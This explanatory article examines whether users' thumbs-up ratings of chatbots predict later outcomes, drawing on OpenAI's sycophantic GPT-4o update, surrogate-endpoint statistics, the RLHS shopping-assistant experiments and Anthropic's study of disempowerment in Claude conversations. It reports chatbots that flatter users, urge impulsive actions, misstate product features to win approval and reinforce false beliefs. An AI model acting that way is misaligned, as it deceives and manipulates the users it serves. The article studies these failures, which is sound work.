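# Do users' ratings of AI assistance predict how things turn out later?

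## Ratings given at once and results seen later

People who use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude can rate the answers they get, usually within seconds and before acting on them. Developers use these ratings to train new versions and to decide which version to release. But it often takes days or months for it to become clear whether an answer helped, and developers mostly don't see the result. A small body of research tries to find out whether the answers people like are also the ones that help them.

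A woman who fell out with a close friend two years ago might describe the quarrel to a chatbot and ask for a message to help reopen contact. She finds the draft warm and well judged, gives it a thumbs-up and sends it. A week later, the friend replies curtly that she had hoped for an apology but got an explanation. The developer receives the thumbs-up but doesn't see the reply, so its record would look the same if the friend had been delighted.

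The woman is invented, but requests like hers are common. Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026) reports that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations are requests for life advice, and that nearly half of those concern conflicts with other people. The figures come from an internal OpenAI document that an employee passed to The New York Times. They do not show how many people ask, or whether they do anything afterwards. Clubic's *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils* describes a study in which Anthropic researchers examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. They found messages drafted by Claude that some users seemed to have sent and then regretted, but cautioned that conversations alone cannot confirm what happened outside them.

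### Forms of approval and their use in training

In-the-moment approval means a user's judgement of an answer or a session, given during it or straight after. Its simplest form is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. Users with no strong feeling either way can skip it, so the ratings come only from those who chose to give them. A post-session score covers a whole conversation or task, often on a short scale. For example, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code often prompts users to rate how well it is doing. The developer can't tell from a low score which of twenty answers caused the trouble.

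Developers also show a user two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI's researchers showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates of the GPT-4o model on their choices. Such a choice only ranks the two answers against each other. The woman in the example might pick the better of two drafts that would both offend her friend, and since she can send only one, nobody will learn how her friend would have reacted to the other.

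Developers also train on ratings by paid reviewers, which are distinct from users' ratings. Financiarul's *OpenAI angajează sute de contractori care citesc conversații ChatGPT*, drawing on an investigation by the outlet 404 Media, describes hundreds of contractors who read real users' prompts and grade the chatbot's responses. Because a contractor did not ask the question and will not live with the answer, the grade may well be more detached than the user's own, but it does not show whether the user approved of the response.

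Ratings shape an assistant mostly through reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model answers practice prompts, a scoring system grades the answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because people cannot grade every practice answer, developers commonly fit a second model, the reward model, to judgements people have already given, and use it to predict how a person would rate a new answer. For choices between two answers, the usual method assigns each answer a number, r, and assumes that the probability of a user picking answer A over answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal numbers give even odds, and a lead of one point gives A a chance of about 73%. Developers fit the reward model by finding the numbers that make users' actual choices as likely as possible. They can also train it to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings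 as yes-or-no labels. Developers then combine this learned reward with others. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published rules of behaviour and liked by users, and that the relative weights of these signals shape the resulting behaviour. A reward fitted only to ratings contains no information about what the user did next, unless the ratings reflect it.

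### Outcomes and the link to them

A delayed outcome is something measured after the session that shows whether the assistance helped. Examples are the friend's reply, recovery from an illness, income, the accuracy of a claim and a score on a loneliness questionnaire. Linkage means connecting two records of the same person or conversation, in this case the thumbs-up and the reply. The follow-up window is the time between the session and the measurement, which was one week in the woman's case.

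The finding can depend on how long after the rating the outcome is measured. The friend might be cold after a week and reconciled after three months, but by then the two may also have met at a wedding, and the message may have had little to do with the reconciliation. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which over 300 college students prepared for exams, some of them with ChatGPT's study mode, which guides a learner through a problem step by step. The exams came soon after the study sessions, and OpenAI concluded that the real question was whether any gains last. Its partners are now studying nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months. However, the trial compared students by their access to study mode, not by how they rated it, so it measured a later outcome without linking it to users' ratings. Much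 of the evidence on AI assistance has the same limitation.

Researchers have asked three questions about later results. One is whether the advice worked, for example whether the user recovered, earned more, passed an exam, or repaired a friendship. These outcomes also depend on things other than the advice. The user may ignore it or follow only half of it, and a forgiving friend may respond well even to a clumsy message. A single case is therefore very little evidence that the advice was good or bad, so a study needs many cases, preferably with a comparison group that received different advice or none.

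Another question is whether factual claims that users approved of later turned out to be wrong. A claim is normally already true or false when the user rates it, even if the user finds out later. This makes it easier to link ratings to outcomes, because a researcher can check the claim against an outside record without following the user. Approval might be a weak guide to accuracy, since people tend to ask about things they do not know and are then poorly placed to judge the answer. OpenAI lists "are the answers correct" and "do users like them" as separate considerations in the design of its rewards. This implies that users' approval can differ from correctness, but does not show how often it does.

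A remaining question is whether heavy affective use of chatbots, meaning use for emotional support, companionship or the expression of feelings, goes with loneliness or lower wellbeing. This has to be assessed over weeks or months, because a user could approve of every message and still end up lonelier. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran two parallel studies of the question, an observational one of behaviour on the platform and a controlled one with recruited participants. MIT Media Lab reported that extended daily use went with worse outcomes, and added that the correlation was not causal. It may arise because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

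### Signals that are not approval

Companies and commentators sometimes treat several other early measures as if they measured approval. These can serve as surrogates, which stand in for an outcome that is slow or expensive to measure, but none of them records a user's judgement.

Time spent is the most familiar measure, but it doesn't show whether a user was satisfied. She might spend an hour with the chatbot because the conversation comforts her, or because its first nine drafts were useless. OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." In the same post, the company says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find the product useful. That inference is reasonable when people want help with a spreadsheet formula, but weaker when they bring personal troubles, since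 somebody may return each evening because nothing has improved.

An intention to follow advice is closer to the outcome than a thumbs-up is, but it still comes before the act. Mediafax's *Și-a căutat iubirea cu ajutorul inteligenței artificiale* summarises a Stanford study, published in Science in March 2026, whose experiments had more than 2,400 participants. Those who received excessively approving answers about a conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. Willingness to apologise is an intention, so researchers would have to follow up later to learn whether these people in fact apologised less.

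Affective cues are signs of emotional engagement in the text of a conversation, such as a pet name for the chatbot or a request for comfort. Researchers usually detect them with an automated classifier, but users do not intend them as evaluations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that in research by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest users' conversations had more emotional content, sometimes including pet names and talk of AI consciousness. A pet name suggests attachment, but a user who gives the chatbot one may still rate its next answer thumbs-down, and a satisfied user of a tax calculator will probably never use one.

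### OpenAI's statements on short-term feedback

Much of the practical interest in these distinctions comes from an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

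OpenAI published a longer explanation on 2 May. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It acknowledged that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The other changes included the handling of memory and fresher data, and OpenAI said only that each change may have played a part. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who with colleagues at The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report more bluntly that the company's teams traced the fault to the excessive weight given to exchanges that users had liked.

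Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Before a launch, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use with those of other users. The version that became the April update did well. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's manner thought it felt off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, a decision the company later said was wrong. The test was arguably unlikely to catch the problem, because it relied partly on the same kind of signal that had helped produce the flattery.

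The episode, though well known, is limited evidence about later outcomes. Users' complaints and the company's own monitoring exposed the fault within about two days, but neither was a follow-up of the people who had pressed thumbs-up. Based on OpenAI's account, training on users' approval can probably push a model towards agreeing with them, but it is not known how often an answer that users approved later turned out badly for them.

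OpenAI's stated aims have changed since. The April promise concerned long-term satisfaction, which is still a user's opinion; the woman might be glad a month later that she had written, whether or not her friend came round. By August 2025 OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave "having done what you came for". It also said it was working on better ways to measure how much ChatGPT helps people in their lives over time, and not only "whether you liked the answer in the moment". That standard is more demanding, and the company did not describe how it would measure it. Meanwhile, OpenAI also had commercial targets for use. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer and safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% rise in daily active users by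 the end of the year.

OpenAI's statements in 2026 mostly repeat that time spent is not its goal. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo wrote that she wanted ChatGPT to be the app that delivers the most value, not the one where people spend the most time. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) restated a commitment to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Nobody can tell which time is non-beneficial without some evidence of what it did for the user. OpenAI has also continued to present record numbers of daily and weekly users as a sign of success.

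OpenAI's most recent answers to criticism concern the quality of the responses. In October 2026 the company said that GPT-5 had reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. It had also consulted more than 80 licensed experts on a new evaluation, which assesses whether a chatbot asks the right questions, recognises urgency and points people to human help when they need it. When The New York Times asked about relationship advice at the end of November, a spokeswoman cited a test that OpenAI had built with mental health experts, according to Infobae. An expert may well see that a draft to an estranged friend sounds defensive when the woman who asked for it does not, but the expert also judges the draft before the friend has read it.

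## Why approval may fail to predict later results

A developer who uses experts' grades or users' thumbs-up to choose between assistants is relying on a surrogate, an early measure that stands in for the later outcome. Statisticians have argued for decades about when this is safe, mostly in medicine, where a trial that waits for deaths can take years but doctors can soon see whether a tumour has shrunk. A surrogate can predict the outcome well among the patients on each drug and still favour the worse drug. Ratings could likewise favour the worse assistant, even if they predict later results well among each assistant's users.

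### Two assistants compared

Suppose a developer randomly assigns 1,000 users to assistant A and another 1,000 to assistant B, and later learns which users did well. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who approve | 600 | 800 |
| Approving users who do well | 420 (70%) | 440 (55%) |
| Other users who do well | 160 of 400 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
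| All users who do well | 580 (58%) | 500 (50%) |

With either assistant, users who approve do better than the rest. A developer who had followed up only A's users would conclude that approval predicts good results. The developer would then expect 70% of B's 800 approving users and 40% of the others to do well, as with A, or 64% overall. The true figure is 50%. Although B gets 200 more approvals than A, 80 fewer of its users do well.

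Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out the condition that fails here. He reserved the word "surrogate" for a measure on which a test for a difference between treatments is also a valid test for a difference in the true outcome. Such a measure must carry some information about the outcome. It must also capture every effect of the treatment on the outcome, so that someone who knows the measure learns nothing more from knowing which treatment a patient had. If W is the assistant, S is whether the user approved and Y is whether the user did well, this requirement is

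P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

Approval in the example does help predict the outcome. But the equation is false, because 70% of A's approving users do well, compared with 55% of B's. If it were true, approving users would do equally well with either assistant, as would non-approving users, and the better-liked assistant would have to come out ahead. Prentice wrote the condition for the rate at which an event such as death occurs over time. Molenberghs (2002) points out that Prentice's working criteria match his definition only for yes-or-no endpoints, like those in the example, and that the criteria are not easy to verify.

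Prentice also stressed that a measure can be a surrogate for some comparisons but not others. Blood pressure may be a surrogate for heart disease in a trial comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not in one comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Tumour shrinkage fails as a surrogate for survival if one treatment has life-threatening side effects, because these affect survival independently of the tumour. By the same reasoning, approval might predict later results fairly well when two assistants differ only in how clearly they explain a recipe, but badly when one has learned to flatter users.

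### The surrogate index

Economists have the same problem of delay when they evaluate job training or smaller school classes. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction of the late outcome. Their method uses two datasets. An experiment supplies the treatment each person received and the early measures, but not the late outcome. A separate observational dataset supplies the early measures and the late outcome, but not the treatment. From the observational data, the researcher estimates the average outcome for people with given early measures s and background characteristics x:

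μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

This prediction is the surrogate index. The researcher calculates it for everyone in the experiment and compares the treated group's average with the control group's. In the simplest, linear case, the researcher multiplies the treatment's effect on each early measure by that measure's weight in predicting the outcome. If a developer has past outcomes only from A's users, approval has a weight of 0.30 (70% minus 40%). B raises approval by 20 percentage points, so the index predicts a gain of 6 points, but the true difference is a loss of 8 points.

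The method needs three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same background characteristics, the chance of getting the treatment doesn't depend on how they would have fared with or without it. Random assignment guarantees this. Surrogacy means that all the early measures together satisfy Prentice's condition. Comparability means that people with the same early measures and background have the same distribution of outcomes in both datasets.

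Randomly assigning users to A or B satisfies unconfoundedness, but comparability fails because the past outcomes come only from A's users. The developer could try to fix this by following up equal numbers of A's and B's users without recording who had which assistant. In the pooled group, about 61% of approving users and 37% of the others do well, and the index still predicts that B is better, now by about 5 points. Surrogacy is still false, and Athey and colleagues show that it has no testable implications when neither dataset contains both the treatment and the outcome. The developer can find the error only by following up B's users and recording that they used B.

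When the assumptions are close to true, the method can save years. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training experiment at four sites in California, with nine years of outcomes. They set aside the long-term outcomes at one site, Riverside, and the treatment assignments at the other three. Their estimates, which used employment, earnings and benefit records from the first six quarters, were close to the programme's actual long-run effects at Riverside. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) applied a surrogate index in a commercial setting. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target based directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

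The Riverside researchers could use early employment to predict later employment, but a thumbs-up is much less closely related to a repaired friendship. Unobserved factors may also affect both the rating and the outcome. For example, a cheerful person may rate generously and recover quickly whatever the chatbot wrote. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) examines how such factors undermine the surrogate index and develops an alternative. To address doubts about surrogacy, Athey and colleagues propose building a library of early measures that have matched long-term effects across several studies. A similar library for chatbots would need outcomes from users of many different assistants.

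### How approval and results come apart

Approval might mean less for B than for A partly because users cannot yet see the consequences. The woman writing to her estranged friend approves of the draft because she expects a warm reply. That expectation comes partly from the chatbot, which may have told her that the message has the right tone. A more confident assistant could raise her hopes and her rating without improving the message. A rating she gives before sending it also cannot reflect later regret, which some Claude users seem to have felt.

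A user may also foresee harm from a response and still approve of it, because the comfort comes first. After a quarrel with a friend, it is pleasant to hear that the friend was in the wrong, while any damage to the friendship builds up over months in which neither of them writes. The rating is then an honest report of how the conversation felt, and comfort is a real benefit, but a developer who counts only the rating gives no weight to what happens in those later months.

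Training on ratings can also weaken the link between approval and later results. Before a developer trains on ratings, users may mostly approve of accurate, clear answers, which also tend to help. Once training rewards approval, it favours anything that raises approval, including flattery and false confidence. Approval then rises but predicts success less well, as between A and B. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable when people use it as a target.

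Internet companies have had this problem with other early measures. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. One participant gave an example of "metric gaming". Activity at 7 days had predicted activity at 60 days across past experiments, but a team could raise the 7-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, which would break the relationship. Participants generally agreed that a surrogate, an early measure used to predict a later one, works well only among experiments of the same class. A surrogate based on changes to notifications could predict poorly in a test of a ranking algorithm.

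The same experts thought it rare for a short-run gain to turn into a long-run loss. A review of 200 Netflix tests found that the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of cases. The exceptions were concentrated in a few areas, including content quality. Facebook removed some of its quality filters for a random group of users, and removing the filters against clickbait and advertising farms had the largest impact. After a month these users were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but was higher than the comparison group's after three months.

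This is some reassurance for a developer who wants to predict later use from early use. It is weaker evidence about whether approval predicts benefit, because the long-run outcomes the platforms measured were mostly activity and revenue. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbots may pose a similar problem, but their examples come from social media, video, search and similar services. They also warn that systematic public evidence is scarce, partly because companies stop obviously bad tests early and reserve long experiments for their most important changes.

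### Student ratings and later marks

University teaching offers a closer precedent, because universities use students' ratings to decide promotions, and the ratings come before anyone knows how much the students will retain. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) compared ratings of calculus teachers with their students' marks in later courses, using data on 10,534 students who attended the United States Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The academy assigns students to teachers at random in its compulsory courses, so good students could not seek out good teachers. Introductory calculus had a common syllabus and common exams, and the teachers divided the marking by question, so a lenient teacher could do little to raise a whole class's marks. All students, including humanities majors, then had to take further courses that build on calculus, including statistics,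 physics and several kinds of engineering.

Carrell and West estimated each teacher's effect on marks in calculus and, separately, in the later courses, allowing for students' earlier test scores and other characteristics. Teachers with higher ratings tended to have students who did better in calculus and worse afterwards. One rating question asked how effective the teacher had been in helping the student learn. Teachers who scored one point higher on this question had, on average, effects 0.54 standard deviations higher in calculus and 0.45 lower in later courses, where the standard deviation is of effects across teachers. Six rating questions gave the same pattern, though three of the six negative results were significant only at the 10% level. The rank correlation between ratings on the learning question and teachers' effects was 0.36 for calculus marks and −0.31 for later marks. The teacher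 with the lowest effect on later marks ranked sixth in the ratings.

The effect on any one student was small. A teacher one standard deviation better than average raised marks by about 5% of a standard deviation among students, in calculus or in the later courses. The reversal may also be limited to calculus. An earlier working paper by Carrell and West covered all subjects and reached the milder conclusion that ratings predicted marks in the current course well but were "poor predictors" of marks in later ones.

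Carrell and West could only speculate about the cause. Less experienced teachers, whose students did better in calculus and worse later, may have taught closely to the exam, while experienced teachers spent time on ideas that helped students later. Or students with a disappointing calculus mark may have worked harder afterwards to make up for it. The study compared teachers, as a developer compares assistants, so within a single class, the students who praised the teacher may still have been the ones who did well later.

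### Training on simulated hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to stop false hope from raising ratings by changing when evaluators give them. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the evaluator judges a conversation as soon as it ends. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before judging the conversation.

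Their theory starts from the user's utility after the conversation:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), summed from t = k to t = k + N.

Here k is the moment the conversation ends and N is the number of later steps the sum includes. The reward r depends on the state of the world s and the user's action a, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. A user who rates at time k has to estimate this sum from their beliefs about the world. Liang and colleagues call this estimate the foresight value. The chatbot has just influenced those beliefs, so it can earn a better rating either by giving better advice or by making the user more optimistic. The hindsight value instead uses the predictions of a world model, a separate simulation of what happens next that does not depend on what the chatbot told the user.

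Liang and colleagues also prove that longer hindsight lowers the maximum error in a comparison. If evaluators compare two assistants on only the first N steps of what follows, the result can differ from the full comparison by at most γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 for an immediate rating, about 3.1 after ten steps and under 0.05 after fifty. The proof covers only how far ahead the evaluator sees, so it doesn't account for errors in a simulated future.

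The main experiments use a shopping assistant. A language model plays a customer who needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the specifications of three televisions, but the customer has to ask about them. After the conversation, the customer buys one of the three or none. Under RLHS, the customer then learns from the world model whether the purchase meets the requirement, compares the conversation with one from a rival store's chatbot, and picks the more satisfactory of the two. Under RLHF, the customer makes the same choice without learning how the purchase turned out. The researchers then train the chatbot on these choices, either by fitting a reward model and applying a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO, or by a more direct method called DPO, which needs no separate reward model.

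The products fell into ten categories and had eight features each, some of which the specifications left unstated. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for this task and the same number each for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. The chatbots were two fairly small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The larger Llama-3.1-70B served as both the customer and the world model. The true utility score was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

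Under RLHF, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. Llama-2-7B trained with PPO ended with an average rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a true utility of −0.71. With RLHS, the rating was 0.41 and the utility 0.18. DPO on immediate ratings lowered utility less than PPO did, to −0.51. In one conversation, the DPO-trained chatbot recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although its specifications didn't list a resolution. The version with hindsight recommended a $1,438 set that did have 8K resolution. RLHF also raised immediate satisfaction and lowered utility for restaurant and course advice.

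Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, on 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a shopping requirement and chose questions from a menu to ask one of the chatbots, which had generated its answers in advance. The participant then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. Liang and colleagues calculated the regret rate from these choices.

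| Average result | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have judged the two chatbots equal, or slightly preferred the one that harmed people. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for users of the RLHS chatbot (p = 0.0005) but not for users of the RLHF chatbot (p = 0.47). This fits the idea that training on approval makes approval a worse predictor of utility, but it does not establish it, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not by themselves show that the two correlations differ. The evidence that the chatbots differed in utility is much stronger (p = 0.00000004).

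The study typically took participants about five minutes, so the follow-up lasted minutes at most and nobody had to live with the wrong television. The researchers also told participants what requirement to shop for, so participants may have cared less about it than real shoppers would. On the other hand, disclosing a single fact lowered the RLHF chatbot's rating by more than a point, and real buyers would eventually discover that fact themselves.

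### Whether simulation can replace observation

There are good practical reasons to use simulation. Real outcomes arrive slowly, and a developer cannot ethically give people bad advice to see what happens. Liang and colleagues add that even an inaccurate simulator can be useful because its mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the user about the future. When they replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the small chatbot model itself, utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

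This argument covers deception, but a simulator can go wrong in other ways. If it wrongly predicts that estranged friends respond well to long explanations, training will favour long explanations, even if the chatbot deceives no one. The data will never include the curt replies that real friends send.

Shopping also suits the method unusually well. Given the customer's requirement and the list of products, true utility depends only on which option the customer chooses. The purchase therefore satisfies Prentice's condition by design, because the chatbot can affect the result only through the purchase. The world model is needed for little more than checking whether the product meets the requirement. Personal advice can affect later results in many ways. A conversation about a quarrel may change the message the user sends, but also her mood, her opinion of her friend and her readiness to ask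 a person for help next time. A simulator would have to predict all of these effects over months. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may be insufficient for complex processes with many stages, and suggest that future versions adapt to the situation and the individual user.

Even users who know how their choice turned out may never learn about the alternatives. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Models at $950 and $770 both had them, but the chatbot trained with RLHS mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and would have had no complaint afterwards, because it met the requirement and the chatbot never mentioned the cheaper one. Liang and colleagues attribute this to partial hindsight, in which the evaluator learns about the chosen product but not the others. They also ran a version that reveals everything,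 but in real life people usually have only partial hindsight. The woman will learn how her friend replied to the message she sent, but not how the friend would have replied to a better one. Asking real users for a second rating after a week would have the same limitation.

Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customers with real people in ten shopping scenarios, with 30 participants each. The language model's preference between two stores always matched the majority's, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. This supports using the model to simulate choices and ratings, but it does not test predictions of what happens after a choice. A developer could test those by following up a random sample of real users and comparing their results with the simulator's predictions, separately for each assistant. Sigerson and colleagues' participants thought that even a few long experiments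 were usually worth running to check a surrogate. They also found that surrogates go out of date as the changes being tested evolve, so the developer would have to repeat the check as the assistant changed.

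## Ratings and signs of regret in Claude conversations

Some users tell a chatbot how its advice turned out. For example, a man who has sent his former partner a message drafted by Claude might return to the conversation an hour later to complain that she has blocked him. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for remarks like this in Claude conversations and examined how often users gave such conversations a thumbs-up. This is the study of 1.5 million conversations that Clubic described. Sharma and McCain listed Anthropic as their affiliation, and their two co-authors listed the University of Toronto. The team released the paper in January 2026, and it later appeared at ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

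### Three kinds of distortion

Sharma and colleagues call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their values, or their actions conflict with those values. They chose these criteria because any of these problems can lead people to do things they later regret. They define values as lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, as opposed to passing preferences.

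Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort her beliefs by persuading her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It could distort her value judgement by pressing her to put economic needs above the environment when she would not do so on her own. It could also distort only her action, if she understands and values the forest but is short of time and submits a public comment written by the assistant that misstates her position.

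A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could lead to one of these distortions. They compare such conversations to a visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about the illness. That control creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor acts entirely in the patient's interest.

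They rated this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, the rating depends mainly on what the assistant does. Leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected is rated mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot is rated severe. For value judgements and actions, the rating depends more on how much the user defers to the assistant. The potential for distorted action is moderate if the user regularly asks what to do about significant decisions, and severe if the user leaves many decisions in different parts of life to the assistant.

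Disempowerment counts as actualised when the transcript contains concrete evidence that the distortion took place. For beliefs, it is enough that the user holds a false belief and either says the conversation strengthened it or has acted on it. For value judgements and actions, Claude must have influenced the user, and the user must express regret, resentment or something similar about it. A user who sends a message Claude drafted and is delighted with the reply therefore doesn't count, nor does one whose message goes badly but who doesn't connect this with Claude.

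### Two sets of conversations

The 1.5 million conversations are a random sample of consumer use of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations with little relevance to the question, such as routine programming. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, classified the rest. If it found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in a conversation, it also looked for evidence of actualised disempowerment. Models then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers did not have to read private chats.

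The ratings come from a separate set of 563,612 conversations between October 2024 and November 2025 in which users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. According to Anthropic, pressing either button shares the full text of the conversation with the company anonymously. Anthropic keeps this feedback longer than ordinary conversations, so Sharma and colleagues could study changes over more than a year. They took about 42,857 conversations from each month except November 2025, which was incomplete, and classified them in the same way.

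The table keeps the two sets apart. The baseline is the share of thumbs-up ratings among all the rated conversations, which was 79.8%.

| Distortion of | Severe potential (December sample) | Actualised (December sample) | Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential (rated set) | Thumbs-up rate when actualised (rated set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% | Above baseline | Above baseline |
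| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None detected | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% | Above baseline | Below baseline |

Sharma and colleagues detected no actualised cases for value judgements in the December sample, but they evidently found some among the rated conversations, since the row for value judgements reports how users rated them. That is plausible, because the rated set covers 14 months and people are more likely to rate a conversation that went notably well or badly. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* introduces the study as an analysis of 1.5 million conversations and then gives the result for value judgements without mentioning the rated set. A reader could easily conclude that users in the December sample had regretted adopting Claude's values, although the researchers detected no such case there.

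In the December figures, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development. The most common target of potential action distortion was messages to friends, relatives and partners, like the one the woman asked Claude to help her write to her estranged friend.

### What the ratings show

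Users gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline rate to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. Sharma and colleagues state the direction of each difference in their text but show its size only on a chart, with 95% intervals. No difference can exceed 20.2 percentage points, because the baseline is 79.8%.

Timing may partly explain why conversations with disempowerment potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Disempowerment potential also became more common, particularly after May 2025, so these conversations came disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall. If all of them had come from the most favourable months, timing alone would have put their rate at 83.7%, or 3.9 points above the baseline.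 Sharma and colleagues found that the pattern held within each topic, but they do not describe a similar check within each month.

It is also unclear what users liked about these conversations. A conversation in which Claude takes the user's side in a quarrel may be warmer, longer or more practical than the average one, and the user may be rating any of these. To separate them, a researcher would need to know how the same user would have rated a different response at the same point, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such data. The classifiers also read only the turns before the message the user rated, so the rating may be a reaction to a reply they did not assess.

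Sharma and colleagues also looked at the popularity of topics as a sign of users' preferences. Among the rated conversations, topics such as mental health (correlation 0.92) and personal relationships (0.83) made up a larger share in months when more of the conversations about them had disempowerment potential. For software development, the correlation was −0.92. This is weak evidence that people seek out disempowering answers, since two things that both rise over a year will correlate even if neither affects the other. The researchers also point out that the same correlations could arise if users disliked disempowerment in every topic but minded it less in some.

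Users gave low ratings to conversations with actualised action or value-judgement distortion, largely because of how the researchers defined these categories. The classifier counted an action only if the user also regretted it or recognised that it was not what they would have chosen. People who have just told Claude that its message damaged their relationship are likely to press thumbs-down more often than others, and Sharma and colleagues themselves attribute the lower rates to the signs of regret. The results for actualised disempowerment have attracted more attention because approval seems to turn into disapproval once people act. Anthropic wrote that users tend to rate such conversations poorly "when they appear to have taken actions based on the outputs", and The Decoder reported the finding in similar terms. But it is not known how everyone else who acted on Claude's advice rated their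 conversations, including those who were glad they did.

The high ratings from users who adopted false beliefs also result partly from how the category was defined. A user who tells Claude "thanks for opening my eyes" about something untrue meets the criteria and is likely to give a thumbs-up. Even so, this is the most informative of the rating results. It suggests that people who come away with a false belief don't rate the conversation lower for it, presumably because they don't know the belief is false. Opus had to judge from the transcript alone whether a belief was false, which is easy for the claim that a dead relative is alive and stalking the user, but much harder for a claim about a romantic interest's hidden feelings.

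### Regret as a measure of what happened later

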